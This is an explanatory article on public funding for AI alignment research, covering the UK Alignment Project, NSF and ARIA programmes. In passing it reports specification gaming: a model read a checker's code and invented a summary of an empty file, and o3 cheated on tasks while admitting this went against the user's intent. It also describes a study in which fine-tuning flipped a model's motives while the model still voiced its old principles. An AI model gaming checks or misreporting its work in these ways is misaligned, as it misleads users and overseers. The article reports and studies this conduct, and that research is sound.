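# Government Funding for AI Alignment Research: Grant Programmes, Central Laboratories and Crash Programmes

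## What public funding for alignment research is, and why governments are asked for it

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as their designers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. The companies that build advanced AI do some of this research, and private foundations pay for more. Since 2023, governments have begun to fund it too. Some proposals go much further, and are modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, or the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The proposals differ over who should do the research. Much of the dispute is about the practical questions of whether researchers outside the companies can study the most advanced models closely enough, and whether a public programme can find the staff and money it needs and still act in time.

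The word "alignment" has several definitions, not all compatible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives a common one, that an AI's goals, values and behaviour should match what its creators or operators intend. It adds that scientists do not know what goals or values present systems have, if any, so in practice current research deals only with behaviour. The UK government also defines alignment in terms of behaviour. A February 2026 press release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, describes it as steering advanced systems to act reliably as people intend, without unintentional or harmful behaviour.

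### A system that meets its target and fails its user

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave AI models a set of small office tasks, each with its own text file, and had them save all their answers in one document. One task was to summarise an article, but its file was empty. The researchers told the models that a program would check only that every task had an answer in the right basic format. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the checking program's code, then made up a summary of an article that did not exist. The summary passed the check, but it would have misled a user who relied on it.

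Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. All the leading models in the study did this at least some of the time in most of its eight test settings. The study also compared four pairs of models before and after a form of training that rewards correct or high-scoring answers, and the rate of gaming rose by 32% to 170%. Telling a model not to exploit a particular flaw reduced gaming but did not eliminate it.

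Misunderstanding does not explain all such cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by an organisation that tests AI models, describes similar behaviour by OpenAI's model o3 on programming tasks. After one case, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 consistently judged its cheating acceptable. METR considers the cheating it saw fairly harmless because it was easy to spot, but worries that if developers respond by penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Alignment researchers are looking for methods that avoid this problem and still work when people cannot judge the output for themselves.

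### Alignment research, evaluation and regulation

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some writers use the term more widely. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for example, also includes leading models in specialised fields, and the agents and robots that run on such models. A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains frontier models.

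Alignment research, evaluation and regulation are three kinds of public work on these models that are often funded or reported on together. Alignment research looks for methods, such as a way to train a model to report the missing article when it is given the empty file. Evaluation tests existing models, for instance by counting how often each one invents the summary. Regulation sets and enforces rules, and might bar a company from selling a model that fabricates documents too often. The three can overlap. For example, Nishimura-Gasparian and his co-authors ran an evaluation, but what they learned about training is directly useful to people looking for a method.

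The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how this mixing happens. It is a research organisation inside the UK's science ministry that tests frontier models, does its own research and funds research elsewhere. Its founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it three functions: evaluating advanced systems, driving basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. The document also states that the institute is not a regulator, will not certify any system as safe and has no responsibility for release decisions. In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and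 biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. Alignment stayed within the institute's scope. AISI's website now lists it beside safeguards (measures against misuse) and control (ways of limiting the harm a model could do even if its alignment has failed), and reports more than 100 technical staff.

Funding for AISI therefore covers more than alignment research, and funding for "AI security" is broader still. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) describes a package of about £600 million, the largest part of which goes to defence against biological threats. Other parts go to cyber defence, a chip design academy and investment in British companies. AISI receives an extra £120 million, with no separate figure for alignment. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* covers the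 same package and describes AISI only as a body that tests powerful models before release.

### The economic argument

The usual case for public money rests on the idea of a public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) defines this as something that is available to everyone and that people can use without leaving less for others. A stable climate is an example. Academic journals are not public goods, because publishers can shut out readers who do not pay, and ocean fish are not, because every catch leaves fewer.

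Knowledge of how to align a model is close to a public good once somebody publishes it. A training method that stops models from inventing documents works as well for the tenth company that adopts it as for the first. People who never buy an AI product also benefit if the method prevents an accident. But the company that did the research pays for all of it and gets only part of the benefit, through fewer complaints and perhaps more customers.

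Suppose, for example, that a method costs £10 million to develop and would be worth £4 million to each of five frontier developers. No developer will pay for it alone, since it would lose £6 million. Yet the method would be worth £20 million to the five together, £10 million more than it costs, and the public would also benefit. The developers could split the bill at £2 million each, but any one of them does better by staying out and reading the results when the others publish. If all five wait, the research does not happen. More generally, a company acting alone pays for research when its own benefit *b* is greater than the cost *c*, while society gains whenever the total benefit *B* is greater than *c*. Projects therefore go unfunded when *b* < *c* < *B*.

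Blomquist and colleagues use the economists' term "free-riding" for waiting in the hope that someone else will pay, and they expect it from governments as well as companies. But they allow that a state with enough at stake may find it worthwhile to provide the good whatever the others do.

A second reason for public funding is that basic research needs most of its money at the start, before anyone knows whether the idea works. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes this, together with the spillover of benefits to others, as the standard reason for public research grants, and says exploratory safety research is very likely in short supply for the same reason.

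*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models part of the argument mathematically. One provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. Imperfect safety training raises each firm's cost per unit of output, and this extra cost shrinks as a power law in the effective amount of safety training data. The provider decides how much to spend on safety before it bargains with each firm over the fee. Because the firms keep part of what the safer model saves them, the provider does not get back the full value of its spending, and it may spend less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. The firms themselves generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

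The result supports the claim that a model's maker captures too little of the benefit, but it covers a narrow case. Tsoy considers faults such as toxic language and unqualified advice, and leaves out catastrophic risks. A company can reduce such faults fairly predictably by buying more data, but nobody knows in advance what a new alignment method will cost or whether it will work.

Companies also have reasons to pay for some alignment research. METR points out that cheating by models is bad for users and therefore for profits. Models that follow instructions also sell better, so the shortage should be worst in work with no product value, such as methods for overseeing future systems whose output people cannot check. The range of work that companies have reason to fund changes over time. Hürriyet Daily News reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during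 testing in 2026, and such incidents give a company more reason to pay for prevention.

Blomquist and colleagues also note that some safety work makes models more capable. Companies then have a commercial motive to do that work, but also a reason to keep it secret, and a government that funds and publishes it may spread abilities it would prefer to contain. Even if the public-goods argument is sound, it does not follow that a government must pay. Philanthropists can also fund public goods, and the insurance paper suggests legally requiring AI companies to join a mutual insurer that pays for shared safety research.

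### Independence, and the doubts about government

The argument from independence is about who chooses the research questions and who checks the answers. According to AISI's 2023 founding document, most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, where neither governments nor anyone else could verify the results. AISI promised evaluations free of commercial pressure, and research that industry and universities could not or did not take up. Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming the institute's chief scientist, wrote in *Why I joined AISI* (2024) that most people at AI companies mean well but work under constant market pressure to put speed before caution. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, a statement by a private fund, argues that companies have an incentive to prefer the safety measures that also improve their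 finances.

Mia Glaese, vice-president of research at the frontier developer OpenAI, concedes part of the point in Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. She says that no single organisation will solve the hardest problems in isolation and that independent teams should test different assumptions. Irving was promoting a recruitment drive, the fund its own grants and Glaese a donation by her employer, but the observation about verification does not depend on their motives. Independence is also a matter of degree, since frontier developers supply some of the money for the UK's grant programme, the Alignment Project.

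The standard doubt is that a government will fund the wrong work, or the right work too late. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) lists what governments and philanthropists should weigh: how promising an approach is, whether it could do harm as well as good, and whether the institution is well placed to do or fund it. It also warns that nobody can easily predict which research will succeed, and that support for alignment research can even increase the risks. METR notes that research on making AI more capable has clear measures of success, such as how fast a program runs, while alignment research has weaker ones. Officials therefore have little basis for judging a grant application or a finished project. Another concern is what economists call additionality, the extent to which a grant pays for work that nobody would have done without it. A public grant adds very little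 if a company was about to do the research anyway.

Public priorities can also change with ministers. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said in February 2025 that AISI's work would not change with its name, but under the same announcement the institute would study a narrower range of subjects. Irving's complaint that safety research was too slow compared with the advance of AI is a reason to spend more on it, but also a reason to doubt a programme that needs many months to choose its grantees.

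### The forms a public effort can take

The lightest form of public funding is a grant. A government body invites proposals, experts judge them, and universities, non-profit groups or companies do the work with their own staff. This lets many teams try different ideas at once, but each depends on other organisations for compute (the computing power used to train, run and study AI models) and access to frontier models.

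In an in-house institute, the government employs the researchers and can direct their work from week to week. AISI is one such institute, though it also makes grants. According to the OECD, AISI was the first government-backed AI safety body and served as the model for institutes in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore.

A central laboratory would be a single publicly funded institution, probably shared by several countries, with its own staff and enough compute for large experiments. Proposals for a "CERN for AI" are of this kind. Supporters hope that pooled funding would buy equipment no university could afford, but one management would then choose the research direction for everyone.

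A crash programme is a national project with a very large budget, a fixed goal and a short deadline. It would give one state far more power than any grant scheme does. AI Impacts' *Friendly AI as a global public good*, an essay on who might provide safe AI, lists large state-sponsored projects as one way governments could take control of AI development from industry, and warns that some part of humanity could then keep the benefits for itself.

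The alternative to all of these is to leave the research mainly to frontier developers, who already have the models, the compute and many of the specialists.

### Chronology

The first date below comes from the OECD. The dates for 2024 and July 2025 come from Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, and the rest come from UK government announcements.

- April 2023: the UK government's Foundation Model Taskforce, the forerunner of AISI, begins work.
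- November 2023: the UK government founds the AI Safety Institute.
- 2024: the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announces its Safeguarded AI programme.
- 14 February 2025: the institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
- July 2025: the White House calls for funding of alignment research, and a week later AISI launches the Alignment Project.
- 20 February 2026: the Alignment Project awards its first grants.
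- 23 October 2026: the UK government announces additional money for AISI.

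## The UK Alignment Project: many grants to outside researchers

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 to fund alignment research by teams outside the institute. Governments, companies, charities and investors contributed money, and the first round funded 60 projects for a total of about £27 million. AISI also published the fund's rules, selection criteria and research agenda, which show how an alignment grant programme works in practice.

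### The case for many small bets

The main reason for spreading the money is that nobody knows which approach to alignment will work. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* (February 2026) gives one of the clearest statements of this argument. Much of OpenAI's own alignment work is on methods that it hopes will keep pace as models become more capable. But it accepts that today's leading methods may not scale as expected, or that a breakthrough could change the problem itself. The most useful research might then come from people who had never relied on those methods. OpenAI also says that companies have no particular advantage in many kinds of research.

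Funding projects that rest on different assumptions can raise the chance that at least one succeeds. If 60 projects each have a 2% chance of producing a method that matters, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. If all 60 instead rest on the same assumption about future AI systems, and that assumption has an even chance of being wrong, each project could still have a 2% chance overall (4% if the assumption holds and zero if it does not), but the chance of at least one success falls to about 46%. Adding more projects that rest on the same assumption could never raise it above 50%.

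AISI therefore looked for people who did not already work on alignment. Its *Alignment Project Application Guidance* welcomed applicants who were just beginning to explore the subject, and said that solving alignment would need experts from fields that had perhaps never considered it.

A grant of a few hundred thousand pounds will pay several researchers for a year or two, but not for experiments on the scale of a frontier developer's own. OpenAI says that companies like itself are uniquely placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute. It has an interest in that division of labour, but it is hard to dispute that such research is expensive. A fund of this kind suits ideas that a small team can test cheaply, and will tend to miss approaches that need a large budget from the start.

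### The research agenda

The agenda, UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, has two goals. The first, AI control, is to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even when they try to. The second, alignment, is to design systems that do not attempt such actions. For a model that manages a company's computers, a control researcher might ask how a monitor could block an attempt to copy confidential files, while an alignment researcher would look for a way to train the model not to make one.

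AISI arranged the agenda by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, so that specialists could go straight to questions in their own field. OpenAI's summary of the disciplines includes computational complexity theory, economic theory and game theory, cognitive science, information theory and cryptography.

A classic question in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, is how a checker with little computing power can verify the claims of a far more powerful system without redoing all the work. People who oversee an AI system more capable than themselves face a similar problem. Economists and game theorists study how to write rules for parties that have their own aims and know things the rule-maker does not. Cognitive scientists can examine how people form the judgements that developers use to train models, and where those judgements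 go wrong. Information theorists and cryptographers study how much a message reveals and how much someone can hide in it.

Some of the fund's advisers particularly want mathematical proofs. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University, argues on the UK AISI website that provable guarantees suit cases where a solution must withstand "optimization pressure". Training pushes a model towards whatever scores well, including tricks like the made-up summary of the empty file. Ordinary testing finds only the tricks that testers think of. A proof could rule out all such tricks, including those testers miss, but only if its assumptions hold for the real system. Nobody yet knows how to state many of those assumptions for a large AI model.

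*Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the agenda as surprisingly theoretical and broad. The breadth follows from the argument for funding many different approaches. AISI said that it covered some fields in more detail because its staff and collaborators had worked on them more so far, not because those fields mattered more. It accepted projects on questions that the agenda did not list, and pointed applicants to the lists that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research had published.

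### The backers and the money

The fund started with just over £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists three forms of support: cash grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services, and venture capital from private funders for companies with commercial alignment products. Transformer reported that Anthropic would also provide compute.

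| | Backers at the launch, July 2025 | Backers that joined by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | AISI, Canadian AI Safety Institute, UK Research and Innovation, Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | Australian AI Safety Institute |
| Companies | AWS, Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Charities, research institutes and investors | Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

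The fund's announcements give amounts for only two of these backers' contributions, the AWS credits and OpenAI's $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), so readers can't work out from them how much of the £27 million came from taxpayers. OpenAI, whose share is about a fifth, says its grant did not influence the selection process and only let the fund pay for more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted. Some people will still worry about company money in a public fund.

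The £15 million fund was large for technical alignment research. By Transformer's count, Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, while the new fund was worth about $20 million. That was a single sum, however, for projects that could run for up to two years. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project* called the fund less than huge, and presumably below what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in a year. It was also much smaller than ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme.

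### How a team applied

Universities, non-profits and companies in any country could apply. They had six weeks, until 10 September 2025, to send in a form called an expression of interest. It allowed 500 words on the problem and the proposed solution, 500 on what the team would produce and when, and 200 on the budget. Applicants also listed their five most relevant pieces of earlier work.

AISI planned to announce the shortlist a week after the deadline. It then gave each shortlisted team a research sponsor, an expert who could suggest changes to the proposal's methods, point out risks and help fit the budget to the research. UK AISI's *How to apply* set aside four weeks for this, ending with the full application deadline on 15 October. The sponsor's help was useful to people from other fields, who might have a good idea but know little about what alignment researchers had already tried.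 Teams that were not shortlisted received no individual feedback.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that AISI kept research sponsors off the final panel to avoid "advocacy bias", since a sponsor who has spent weeks on a proposal will naturally want it to succeed. A separate panel assessed the full applications and a selection board made the decisions. However, sponsors judged the expressions of interest at the first stage, where most applications failed, so they had a large influence on which ideas reached the final panel.

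Applications had to satisfy all five of the fund's criteria:

- **Relevance:** the project addresses a well-defined problem within the fund's aims.
- **Feasibility:** the team has a realistic plan, timetable and budget, and has thought about what might go wrong.
- **Innovation:** the idea is original and goes beyond a small improvement on existing work.
- **Actionability:** the project will produce something that developers, regulators or other researchers can use.
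- **Capacity:** the team has the expertise and track record to do the work, and the resources it asks for are reasonable.

These requirements conflict, because the most original proposals often have the least certain plans, and a pure mathematician who has never worked on AI may find it hard to explain how a company would use the results. Requiring applications to pass every test favours projects that are fairly good in all respects over those that are brilliant in one and weak in another. That is an awkward way to fund long shots, although AISI said it had no preference between theory and experiment, or between immediate and long-term benefits.

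Each funder in the coalition could also review and score applications by its own criteria, so the Alignment Project was more a shared application system than a single fund. Some funders accepted applications from companies, and funders other than AISI could set different terms in their grant agreements. This made it easier to bring in new backers, but applicants could not tell from the published criteria alone how every funder would judge a proposal.

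### Terms for the grantees

Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and covered all eligible costs, including salaries, travel, software licences, computing and the share of office costs that directly supported the project. Grantees could not spend the money on lobbying, staff training or equipment meant mainly for use after the project ended. They kept the intellectual property in whatever they produced, but gave the fund a free worldwide licence to use it.

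AISI recommended 4 to 6 months for projects it funded directly, and 6 to 24 months for those in the wider programme. It originally wanted work to start within two weeks of signing the grant agreement, which gave a clear advantage to teams with staff already in place. At a webinar in August 2025, one applicant pointed out that the deadline left no time to recruit researchers, so any delay in hiring would shorten the project.

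The fund pays monthly in arrears, once the grantee has reported on its milestones, though it can make one payment in advance in exceptional cases. A team that spends £40,000 a month therefore has to cover the first £40,000 itself until it is reimbursed. A university can usually do this easily, but a new non-profit may have to borrow or delay its work. The arrangement protects public money against projects that never deliver, but it also makes the scheme harder to use for the small independent groups it was meant to attract.

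The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation, so most doctoral students could take part only as collaborators. AISI would end the grant agreement if the lead researcher moved to another university. A company could be ineligible if it had received more than £315,000 in certain kinds of UK subsidy over three financial years.

### The first round in numbers

The project attracted far more applications than it could fund. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and that AISI shortlisted 101. On 27 November 2025 Irving (2025), the institute's chief scientist, appealed for donors on the social network Bluesky, saying that about 100 of the applications were very promising and that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short of what it needed to support them.

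Three months later, on 20 February 2026, the government announced several new backers, including OpenAI and Microsoft, at the AI Impact Summit in India. AISI said the additional funding was £12 million, which brought the total to £27 million, and named the first 60 projects. Researchers from 42 countries had applied, and the chosen projects came from eight of them, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

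About 7.5% of all applications succeeded, or 59% of those shortlisted. The £27 million total works out to an average of £450,000 for each of the 60 projects. A later account by former AISI staff puts the total at £30 million, which would raise the average to £500,000. Both averages are approximate because the announcements do not make clear how much of the total is cash and how much is compute.

Irving's appeal implies a much lower average cost. The original £15 million plus another £13 million to £17 million would have paid for about 100 projects, at roughly £280,000 to £320,000 each. The fund eventually reached almost £28 million, the lower of his two totals, but supported only 60 projects. The final panel may have preferred the more expensive projects, or the February total may include credits that Irving had left out. AISI has not explained the difference.

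The process also took longer than planned. AISI had intended to tell applicants the outcome between 5 and 19 November 2025, but it did not announce the awards until nearly seven months after the launch. The search for donors may have caused part of the delay, since Irving was still looking for money a week after decisions were due. If so, the wait also let the fund support more teams.

### What the grants bought

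The most prominent grantee is LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop a system called Scientist AI. The system is meant to explain and judge claims with as little tendency as possible to act on its own, unlike the goal-pursuing agents most companies are trying to build. Part of the project deals with training data. Language models learn from web pages that mix facts, opinions and lies, and they can pick up bad habits from the people who wrote them. LawZero's "contextualization" system tracks where information came from and how trustworthy it is, so that the model can distinguish "this is true" from "someone claimed this".

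The other part of the LawZero project splits reasoning between a component that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can read the exchange. The researchers train the checker to have minimal agency, because a checker with goals of its own might have a reason to deceive. But readable text does not necessarily reveal everything that influenced a model's answer, so LawZero will need to show that the exchange can be trusted. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, which guides its direction and research focus. The fund's rules said that assessors would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, but AISI's announcement of the grant does not mention his board role.

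Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying mechanism design and information design, the branches of economics that study how rules, incentives and access to information shape behaviour. They plan to model how an AI system adapts to a user's preferences over time and the resulting trade-offs. They will also study what an AI system should remember. A human adviser who has seen a confidential document cannot choose to forget it, but an operator could erase it from an AI system's memory after getting the advice. Rules that would fail with people might therefore work with AI systems. An economist could see this question more easily than a machine-learning engineer.

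At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on the training process. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce its errors. Many settings of the weights can do equally well on the training data yet produce different behaviour in new situations, and with present methods it is hard to predict which one training will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The grant pays for tests at a meaningful scale, including whether the method can steer training away from simple but misaligned solutions. The researchers first have to show that the mathematics still holds for the kinds of models companies use.

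Stanford researchers are also involved in two more theoretical projects, which Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes briefly. Benjamin Van Roy is developing a general mathematical model of how training could produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. A precise model would help researchers see which parts of training create the danger, and perhaps settle some disagreements that now rest on intuition. John Duchi leads the other project, with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari, on what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences. Developers often train models on people's choices between two answers, but those choices may show what people find flattering or easy to read, not what they would want after careful thought.

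These examples support AISI's claim to have attracted people from other disciplines. But none of the five projects is likely to give developers a finished method within a few months, and it may take years to tell whether the money for the theoretical ones was well spent.

### An early result

A more practical study, *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), appeared in September 2026. It acknowledges funding from the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). As of October 2026, no other published result crediting the Alignment Project was known.

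The study is about a gap in the usual way of training AI models. A model first learns from a vast amount of text, and developers then use examples and rewards to turn it into an assistant. They cannot demonstrate good behaviour in every situation, so they have to hope that the model will apply what it has learned to new ones. Alignment midtraining adds a stage between the two, in which the model trains on many documents about the principles or motives it should have. If this worked well, the later examples would only need to bring out motives the model already had.

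The researchers tested the idea with an invented shipping business. A model is given details of five ships and a trade route, and has to choose which ship to send. It can follow a charter of seven rules or maximise profit. The researchers trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who seek profit. They then trained both groups on 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice, so the examples did not show which motive was right.

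Midtraining worked at first. In cases where the charter and profit conflicted, the version of the largest model trained on the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the version trained on profit chose profit 92% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. After that, the charter version followed the charter 13% of the time, and the profit version chose profit 46% of the time. Fewer than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) had outweighed the effect of 190 million tokens of midtraining.

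The altered model described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as readily as before. A developer who only asked the model about its principles would have missed the change.

The researchers also tested whether a model would follow rules not demonstrated in the final stage of training. They gave examples of only five of the charter's seven rules. Midtraining on the whole charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The improvement shrank when the midtraining documents described those two rules without demonstrating them. This is a serious limitation, because the method is supposed to help most with behaviour that developers cannot demonstrate. Midtraining also had much less effect when the researchers replaced worked examples with a form of reward-based training.

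Baines and colleagues conclude that there is not enough public evidence to say that midtraining can solve the central difficulties of aligning powerful systems. Their study shows that a small amount of conflicting data can undo the effect of midtraining in a controlled setting, and developers can now check this for themselves. It does not show that the companies' own methods fail, because it used an artificial task and a much shorter version of the usual training process. Baines and colleagues also warn that frontier developers may do things differently in private.

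The study is an encouraging example of the research that the Alignment Project's grants can support. It gives an independent and mostly negative assessment of a prominent method, which a company using that method might have had little reason to publish. It used models that anyone can download, with up to about 110 billion parameters (weights), and did not need a frontier model. But the study had two funders, so it is unclear how much of the work depended on the Alignment Project's money.

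### The second round that did not open

When AISI announced the first grants in February 2026, it said applications for the next round would open that summer, and its website still gave that date in March. By 13 August, AISI had changed the notice on its web page *The Alignment Project* to say it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run further academic grant programmes.

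AISI gave no reason in the notice, and no public explanation has come to light. Money may have been a problem, because the first round had depended on a late search for donors. Staffing may have been another, because AISI's alignment team, which had reviewed the applications with Irving and offered support to grantees, has since left.

It has also not named a successor to the fund. The extra £120 million for AISI in the October 2026 package is meant to support its testing and research, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. Neither that article nor The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* mentions a new grant scheme for alignment, although some of the money could go to one.

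The loss of the second round is a problem for the strategy of making many small bets. A funder that starts 60 projects expects most of them to lead nowhere, and needs money in reserve to expand the few that do well. Grantees can ask the Alignment Project for more money, but it does not guarantee any. Without further grants, the researchers whom AISI drew in from economics or pure mathematics may return to their old subjects. AISI had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals for future rounds. Many of the 41 teams that reached the shortlist but won no grant had done weeks of work with a sponsor, and some of that work will now be wasted unless another funder funds them.

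### AISI's smaller grant schemes

AISI had run smaller grant schemes before the Alignment Project. Its Systemic Safety Grants, announced at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, supported research on protecting infrastructure and public systems such as hospitals, banks and energy networks from the risks of AI. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* reports 20 awards of up to £200,000 each, so the round cost at most £4 million. In March 2025 AISI opened the Challenge Fund, which offered universities and non-profits grants of £50,000 to £200,000. It covered subjects including cyber-attacks, misuse of AI and ways to stop people getting round a model's safeguards. Neither scheme was mainly about alignment, but both used a two-stage application like the one AISI later adopted for the Alignment Project.

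The Challenge Fund had one requirement that the Alignment Project's five criteria lack. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, proposals had to offer research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This test of additionality is difficult to apply because every applicant has a reason to claim they meet it. It would have been especially relevant to the Alignment Project, where some applicants were well-known professors or organisations that could have raised money elsewhere. AISI allowed grantees to take money from other funders if they declared it, but it has not published an estimate of how many of the 60 projects would have gone ahead without its funding.

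## Grants from national science and advanced-research agencies

AISI had to write rules, recruit reviewers and look for donors before it could award the Alignment Project's first grants. National research agencies already have budgets, standard contracts with universities, long lists of expert reviewers and legal authority to fund AI research. In the United States, a hearing paper from the House Science Committee (2026) traces part of that authority to the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which gave duties to several federal bodies, including the National Science Foundation.

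Agency grants can also help train researchers. Much of a typical university grant pays doctoral students and junior researchers, and a grant of three or four years can support a student through most of a doctorate, which the Alignment Project's grants of up to two years cannot do. If few people know how to do alignment research, training students may matter as much as the papers the grants produce.

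These agencies follow two main models. A science agency publishes a call, asks outside scientists to judge the proposals and funds the best ones. The researchers then mostly decide for themselves how to proceed. An advanced-research agency instead hires a programme director for a few years, with a goal and a budget. The director chooses teams whose work should fit together, and can stop a line of work that no longer looks useful. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the best-known example, and the UK government modelled its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) on it. Peer review protects against one person's mistaken enthusiasm, but a director can change course faster.

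### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main US government funder of basic computer science in universities. In February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, it opened a programme on the safety of systems that use machine learning. The call for proposals, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), announced $20 million over two years for about nine projects a year. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme. NSF barred staff of Open Philanthropy and its partner, Good Ventures, from taking part in proposals.

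The programme's idea of safety came from engineering. Federal News Network described the programme as an attempt to apply lessons from building bridges and aeroplanes to software. Michael Littman, the NSF division director responsible, wanted software that stays safe after installation as it adapts to new data.

Applicants had to say in plain English what "safe" meant for their whole system and list the conditions under which the system would stay safe. They also needed a way to measure whether the system met that standard, and a plan to test the method. A team building a delivery drone might promise that it never comes within five metres of a person in winds below a certain speed, then test that promise in simulation and on a real drone. NSF returned proposals without review if they left out any required part.

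The call covered alignment without using the word. Among the "silent failures" that developers must prevent, NSF listed "competently achieving unintended objectives", which describes Claude's invented summary of an empty file well. NSF also said that researchers may need to inspect a model's internal logic to find some safety problems, because testing from the outside would miss them. It excluded research on defending systems against attackers and projects that would improve safety only as a side effect of better accuracy.

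Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. The larger projects had to include experiments on an actual system. Only US universities and non-profit research organisations could apply.

On 31 October 2023 NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, an average of just under $1 million each. Three of them show the range:

- At Harvard, researchers would look for mathematical assurances that generative AI systems such as ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behaviour, in both the near and the long term.
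- At the University of California, Los Angeles and the University of Illinois, a team would develop algorithms to check and enforce safety constraints on AI systems that generate sequences, as language models do with text. NSF's summary mentions aligning AI systems with human values.
- At the University of Virginia, researchers would stress-test the software of self-driving vehicles with rare but realistic situations, then train it to avoid the failures they found.

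Most of the other projects were closer to Virginia's than to Harvard's, covering robots, power systems, and learning methods for machines that act in the physical world. These are real safety problems, but they usually don't involve doubt about the system's goal. A car that misreads an unusual junction, for example, has usually made an error of perception. Some of the methods could still carry over. Princeton's project was to build a supervisor that watches a robot's actions and intervenes when necessary, and AI control researchers want something similar for language models. But only the Harvard and California–Illinois projects were clearly about generative AI. At the average grant size, they would have received about $2 million in total.

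The programme had only two rounds. NSF planned another $10 million for the second, with proposals due in January 2024. Potomac Officers Club's *NSF Pursuing AI-Based Safe Learning-Enabled Systems Research* described that deadline as the "second and final" one, and NSF has since archived the programme's page. The nearest successor is AI Forge, which NSF developed with DARPA and which focuses more on national security. A two-round programme can start several doctorates, but it gives young academics little reason to build a career on the subject.

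### A proof before the AI system may act

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million and a much more specific goal. Dalrymple's plan for the programme he would direct, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), starts from the premise that ordinary testing can show that a model is dangerous, but a clean result gives very little assurance that it is safe.

If a developer asks a model 1,000 questions and gets no dangerous answers, the developer can be 95% confident that the model gives dangerous answers to fewer than about 0.3% of such questions. If users then ask a million similar questions, nearly 3,000 of the answers could still be dangerous. The test also provides very little information about other kinds of questions, or about what happens when a user builds the model into a larger program that calls it many times.

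Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covers every situation the designers consider plausible, including ones they never tried. Let *I* be the set of all those starting conditions, and *C* any one of them. The aim is to prove that

P(unsafe outcome | *C*) ≤ *p*, for every *C* in *I*,

where *p* is the highest acceptable risk. The set *I* may be infinite, so no amount of testing could cover it. A mathematical proof could.

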